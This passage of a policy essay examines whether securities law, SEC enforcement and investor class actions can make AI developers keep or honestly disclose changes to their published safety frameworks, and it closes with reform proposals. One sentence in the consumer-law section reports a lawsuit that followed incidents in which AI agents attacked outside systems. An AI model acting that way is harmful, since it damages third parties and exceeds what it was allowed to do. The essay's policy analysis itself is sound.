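
Suits against the companies that publish safety frameworks have so far followed the general pattern. The D&O Diary reports that investors who sued over Microsoft's Copilot assistant complained about the product's business prospects.

Even a well-known safety failure doesn't guarantee a successful class action. Investors sued Boeing after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in January 2024, arguing that the company had misled them about its commitment to safety. In July 2026 the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Virginia, reversed an order letting them sue as a class. According to Cornerstone Research, the court found that the investors had not explained how they would measure their losses, which was also the problem for BP's investors.

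Suppose, for illustration, that a developer estimates a 5% chance of being sued over a misleading safety statement and a 40% chance that such a suit would end in a settlement. At the median settlement of $18 million, the expected cost is $360,000. But settlements grow with investors' losses. If a scandal took 10% off the value of a $1 trillion company, investors would lose $100 billion on paper. A settlement of 1% of that loss would cost $1 billion, raising the expected cost to $20 million.

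A threat of that size would not persuade a developer to keep a pledge that costs it $3 billion in sales. But the law requires only that the developer not mislead investors about having dropped the pledge, and an accurate announcement may cost very little. A modest risk of liability could therefore lead a developer to disclose a change honestly, even though it would be far too small to prevent the change.

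### What the SEC is pursuing

The SEC is less of a threat than it was when it sued SolarWinds. It brought 456 enforcement actions in fiscal 2025 (Cooley, *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results Emphasizing Focus on Fraud*, 2026) and 348 in fiscal 2026, which ended in September. Actions against public companies fell by 71% in fiscal 2026 (Randall, *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins*, 2026).

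WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) warns companies not to relax, because the agency's leaders see the past year as a starting point and want their staff to do more. Alston & Bird (2026) adds that weaker enforcement does not predict the risk of private lawsuits, which depends on whether a fall in the share price gives investors a plausible claim. Both firms defend companies and sell advice on these risks, but the filing figures support Alston & Bird's point.

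In its announcement for fiscal 2025, reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the SEC also criticized its previous leadership's "aggressive pursuit of novel legal theories" and said it had refocused on fraud. A case claiming that a developer had inadequately explained a policy change would be novel, unlike an ordinary fraud case over an invented safety test.

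The SEC's retreat from ESG cases began before the current leadership arrived. In March 2021 it set up a climate and ESG task force to look for misstatements by companies and funds. Barnes & Thornburg's *SEC ESG and Climate Enforcement* says the task force's web page disappeared in June 2024, and the public learned that the task force had been disbanded only when Bloomberg reported it that September. An SEC spokesperson said the expertise "now resides across the Division." Fenwick's *SEC Disbands Climate and ESG Task Force* (2024) reports that the agency promised to keep pursuing false ESG claims if they increased, and said that false claims about AI were already increasing.

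Cases over AI have continued. In February 2025 the SEC created a unit for cyber and emerging technologies whose priorities include fraud involving AI. In August 2026 it settled with GenesisAI, a start-up that had raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 small investors. The SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) alleges that the company forecast revenue of up to $250 million without a reasonable basis and claimed to have a customer waitlist that did not exist. The founder agreed to pay about $109,000 without admitting the allegations.

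In the GenesisAI case, the SEC alleged only negligence, against a company with no listed shares. A larger developer that carelessly told private investors it had completed a safety test when it had not could face the same charge. But GenesisAI's claims were about money, and the SEC has not yet brought a comparable case over a safety framework.

### The case for saying less

A company that fears a lawsuit can respond by being more accurate or by being less specific. Defense lawyers writing in the Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper, recommend both. They tell companies to limit claims about current technology to what current data support, and to describe unfinished products in forward-looking terms, with disclaimers.

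The second kind of advice could remove most of a safety framework's usefulness. A developer might replace "we will release no model until an outside laboratory has tested it" with "we aim to seek outside testing where appropriate." The new sentence would be hard to prove false, but people outside the company couldn't learn from it whether a test would take place.

Recent rulings give companies a reason to edit this way. In the suit over Cruise, the court let claims about the technical phrase "Level 4 autonomy" proceed but dismissed claims about "fully driverless." Law360's *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (2026) concludes that technical AI terms may increase a company's legal risk, because a judge who can't assess them at an early stage is more likely to let the claim continue. A developer could respond by describing its safeguards in everyday words, which would be less informative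 to experts.

General warnings have become safer for companies in New York too. The clothing retailer Gap had warned that it might misjudge demand, and investors said it already had with its plus-size range. In May 2026 the Second Circuit ruled for Gap because misjudging demand is a "ubiquitous" risk in the industry, and no reasonable investor would take the warning to mean that it had not happened yet. The court distinguished this kind of risk from risks tied to particular events. A developer's warning that "safeguards may sometimes fail" looks more like Gap's than a warning that it "could" suffer a theft of model weights, which is closer to Facebook's.

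Many companies have become quieter about their climate goals, a practice known as greenhushing. South Pole, a company that sells carbon credits and climate advice, surveyed about 1,400 companies with sustainability staff and published the results in January 2024. Some 58% said they were cutting back their climate communications, and 44% said talking about climate had become harder over the previous year. The survey relied on self-reports and can't separate fear of lawsuits from fear of bad press or political attacks.

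*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) avoids the problem of self-reporting by tracking what happened to the emissions targets that 1,041 companies had set for 2020. Of these companies, 88 (about 9%) missed their targets, and another 320 (31%) stopped mentioning theirs in their reporting. Jiang, Kim and Lu found no significant share price reaction when companies failed, although announcing the targets had earlier improved their press coverage and environmental ratings.

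Those results fit the objection well. A company gained something by making a promise and lost little when it stopped mentioning it. Without a fall in the share price, investors could not have shown a loss, so the threat of a lawsuit would have given the company little reason to explain itself. But the study does not show that fear of liability made the targets disappear. Some companies may have lost interest or been bought by others.

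Research on financial disclosure comes closer to measuring the effect of liability, but its findings are mixed. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009) examined companies sued in 827 class actions over their disclosures and found that, if anything, they told investors less afterward. Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018) studied state laws that made one type of shareholder suit harder to bring and found that companies then issued more forecasts. Houston and colleagues (2019) studied court decisions that changed the expected cost of securities class actions and found that companies issued more forecasts, especially warnings of bad news, when that cost rose.

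These findings may be compatible. A company expecting poor earnings will have to report them within weeks, so an early warning reduces the number of investors who can later say the company deceived them. A developer that weakens a safety practice may never have to disclose the change, so its situation is closer to that of the companies whose climate targets vanished.

### What the change in wording can show

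Anthropic's framework has become less firm in places. Version 3.0 dropped the phrase "we will pause training," which was in version 2.2, and version 3.4 uses phrases such as "we will aim to."

OpenAI's policy became less specific in a way that a search for "aim to" would miss. Its first framework, published in December 2023, allowed it to deploy a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards scored "medium" or lower. The April 2025 version still firmly requires safeguards before highly capable models are released, but OpenAI dropped the score and now judges whether the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. An outsider would find that judgment harder to contradict than a score.

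The objection predicts these changes, but they have several other possible causes. Anthropic cited competition and the rigidity of its old system. Its staff had also learned how difficult some of the safeguards were to build. California's penalty for breaking a legally required framework took effect less than two months before version 3.0.

Fear of securities suits also explains the pattern of edits poorly. Rule 10b-5 creates the most legal risk for statements of present fact and the least for sincere promises about the future. Anthropic kept a precise description of its current filters and a fixed timetable for its Risk Reports, but gave up the promise to pause. A lawyer worried mainly about investor suits would have revised the description of the filters first. The promise to pause could have cost the company the most to keep, which suggests that cost influenced the revision more than the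 risk of a fraud claim did.

Comparing companies does not settle the question either. Google's parent company and Meta are both publicly traded. Google wrote in its first framework, in May 2024, that it was "aiming to" evaluate its models at set intervals, while Meta said in February 2025 that it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce. If exposure to shareholder suits determined the wording, the two documents should have been more alike.

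Earlier drafts with the lawyers' comments would be much better evidence. So would a comparison of how developers reworded their frameworks after a court ruling that raised the legal risk for only some of them.

### Why developers may stay specific

Vagueness can cost a developer sales. A bank choosing between two models learns nothing from "we take safety seriously," and it can require by contract that the developer describe its tests. If one developer supplies the details and another refuses, the bank may choose the first.

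Researchers also pay attention to companies' safety promises. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024, saying safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products," and joined Anthropic within two weeks. His resignation does not show how most recruits choose an employer, but a company competing for a small pool of safety specialists has some reason to make promises those specialists can check.

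The largest developers also can no longer stay silent, because California requires them to publish a framework and New York soon will. If lawmakers find the frameworks empty, they can pass stricter rules, so developers that want to avoid such rules have a reason to publish something substantial. But the state laws let developers word their frameworks cautiously, and California's penalty for breaking a framework gives them another reason to do so.

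The most persuasive reply is that some vagueness is an improvement. Suppose a developer's draft says "outside experts test every model," and its lawyer discovers that they test only the largest ones. The lawyer might change the sentence to "outside experts test our most capable models before release," which promises less but tells the reader which models are tested and when. But if the lawyer changes it to "we value outside expertise," the company reduces its legal risk by removing that information. Securities law permits either edit, so the outcome depends on whether customers, staff or regulators insist on the detail.

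### Who pays and who is protected

A settlement deters executives less than its size suggests, because they rarely pay it. Insurance covers much of most settlements and the company usually pays the rest, so current shareholders bear that part. *Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of public companies had paid anything themselves.

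Suppose a developer settles for $300 million. Its insurers pay $100 million, the company pays $200 million, and the investors' lawyers take $75 million of the total. A pension fund that still owns 1% of the company and has 1% of the claims receives $2.25 million. The fund's shares lose $2 million in value because the company paid out $200 million. The fund gains $250,000, before counting the higher insurance premiums the company will pay in future.

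The transfer is not entirely circular. An investor who bought during the deception and has since sold receives money without bearing the cost, and a lawsuit can expose internal records and embarrass executives. Some executives also face personal liability. In March 2026 a jury found that Elon Musk had misled Twitter's investors about how many of its accounts were fake. The case was one of only three securities class actions to reach a verdict in the first half of that year. Rules requiring listed companies to recover bonuses from executives would not help after a false safety claim, because they apply only when a company has to correct its financial statements.

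A deeper criticism is that the law protects the wrong people. In *Is Everything Securities Fraud?* (2022), Emily Strauss, a law professor at Duke, studied suits that shareholders bring after a company has harmed someone else, such as its customers or workers. She found that courts dismissed these suits less often than ordinary shareholder suits, and that the suits settled for more. The title comes from the columnist Matt Levine's running joke that almost any corporate misconduct can become a fraud claim if the company failed to disclose it.

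This finding suggests that a developer should worry more about investor suits after a real accident than the record of AI suits implies. If a model helped someone release a dangerous pathogen, shareholders could recover part of their stock losses under Rule 10b-5, but the people who fell ill could recover nothing under it. They would have to sue under other laws, against a company that might already owe its investors billions.

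Investors also have a limited interest in preventing such an accident, since they can lose no more than their shares are worth. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion, and a catastrophe would cost its shareholders $400 billion and everyone else $10 trillion. A policy change that raises the chance of the catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points costs shareholders $400 million on average and the public $10 billion. If the change also earned the company $1 billion, shareholders would come out $600 million ahead on average, despite the much larger expected loss to the public. Disclosing the change accurately would not alter that, and might raise the share price.

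Consumer law can address some of this harm directly. In November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same California law the state is using against OpenAI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders instead of damages, after a series of incidents in which AI agents attacked outside systems. The nonprofits don't need to own shares, but as private plaintiffs they must show that they lost money or property. The Florida Attorney General is also suing OpenAI in the public interest and wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable, which would avoid making shareholders pay for an executive's conduct.

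### Proposals for reform

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly et al., 2025) is the most detailed proposal for using securities law to oversee AI. Ilan Strauss and Tim O'Reilly run a project on AI disclosure at the Social Science Research Council, a nonprofit. Their team examined 7,856 AI-related Form 8-K reports that 1,741 companies filed between November 2022 and September 2025. Of the reports an AI model could read, it classified about two-thirds as positive in tone. Companies rarely mentioned safety or guardrails and mostly used the form to announce deals and good results.

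Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to treat AI much as it has treated cybersecurity since 2023. Companies would report serious AI incidents on Form 8-K within four business days and describe each year how they manage AI risks and who is responsible. The SEC would first publish guidance with examples of what counts as important, including "impactful changes to safety guardrails."

The guidance would come closest to covering a weakened framework. It would call for a company's lawyers to review any change to guardrails or policies likely to affect how often a model produces harmful output or the company's exposure to regulators. A developer that switched off its filter against help with biological weapons would have to consider a report. Anthropic's removal of its general promise to pause might not qualify, because it changed what the company might do later without immediately affecting its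 models.

The new item on Form 8-K would be narrower still. Strauss and colleagues would require a report only when there is a meaningful effect on the business, so that companies do not have to report every technical change. This keeps the proposal within the SEC's usual role, but a developer could abandon an important protection and have nothing to report until something went wrong. A duty to explain would have to apply when the policy changed.

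They also want to require large private companies to file public reports. Among other changes, they suggest that a company should register once it has raised $1 billion under the main exemption for private sales or has 250 shareholders. Under that rule, Anthropic would probably have been filing reports by the end of 2023, and investors could have read about its framework in those reports each time the company later revised it. SpaceX went public in June 2026 and Anthropic on 19 November, but the change would still matter for OpenAI and for any new developer that grows as quickly. It would require Congress, at least in part, to reverse a policy it adopted in 2012 to make raising money easier.

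Requiring more disclosure would not by itself make disclosures less vague. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that many companies already describe AI risks in boilerplate, and a new annual section could lead to more of it. The SEC could reduce the incentive to be vague by protecting developers that give details. For example, it might exempt a company from SEC negligence charges if the company publishes the old and new wording side by side and gives its reasons in good faith. Private investors already have to prove at least recklessness under Rule 10b-5, so such a company would have little to fear from them unless it had lied.

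In *Not Everything Is About Investors* (2020), the law professor Ann Lipton proposes a separate system of disclosure for the general public, which would apply to large companies whether or not they sell shares to the public. She observes that employees, customers, journalists and local communities have long used securities filings to learn about large companies, although Congress designed the filings for shareholders. The public loses that information when companies stay private, and campaigners who want more of it have to argue that investors need it.

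Under a system like hers for AI, it would no longer matter whether a safety pledge affected the share price. A developer would have to report a change because it affected people's safety, even if investors were pleased. The system would also face legal difficulties that the SEC's rules mostly avoid. Companies would probably argue that the government was forcing them to speak on a disputed subject, and Congress would have to choose an agency that could tell whether their reports were true.
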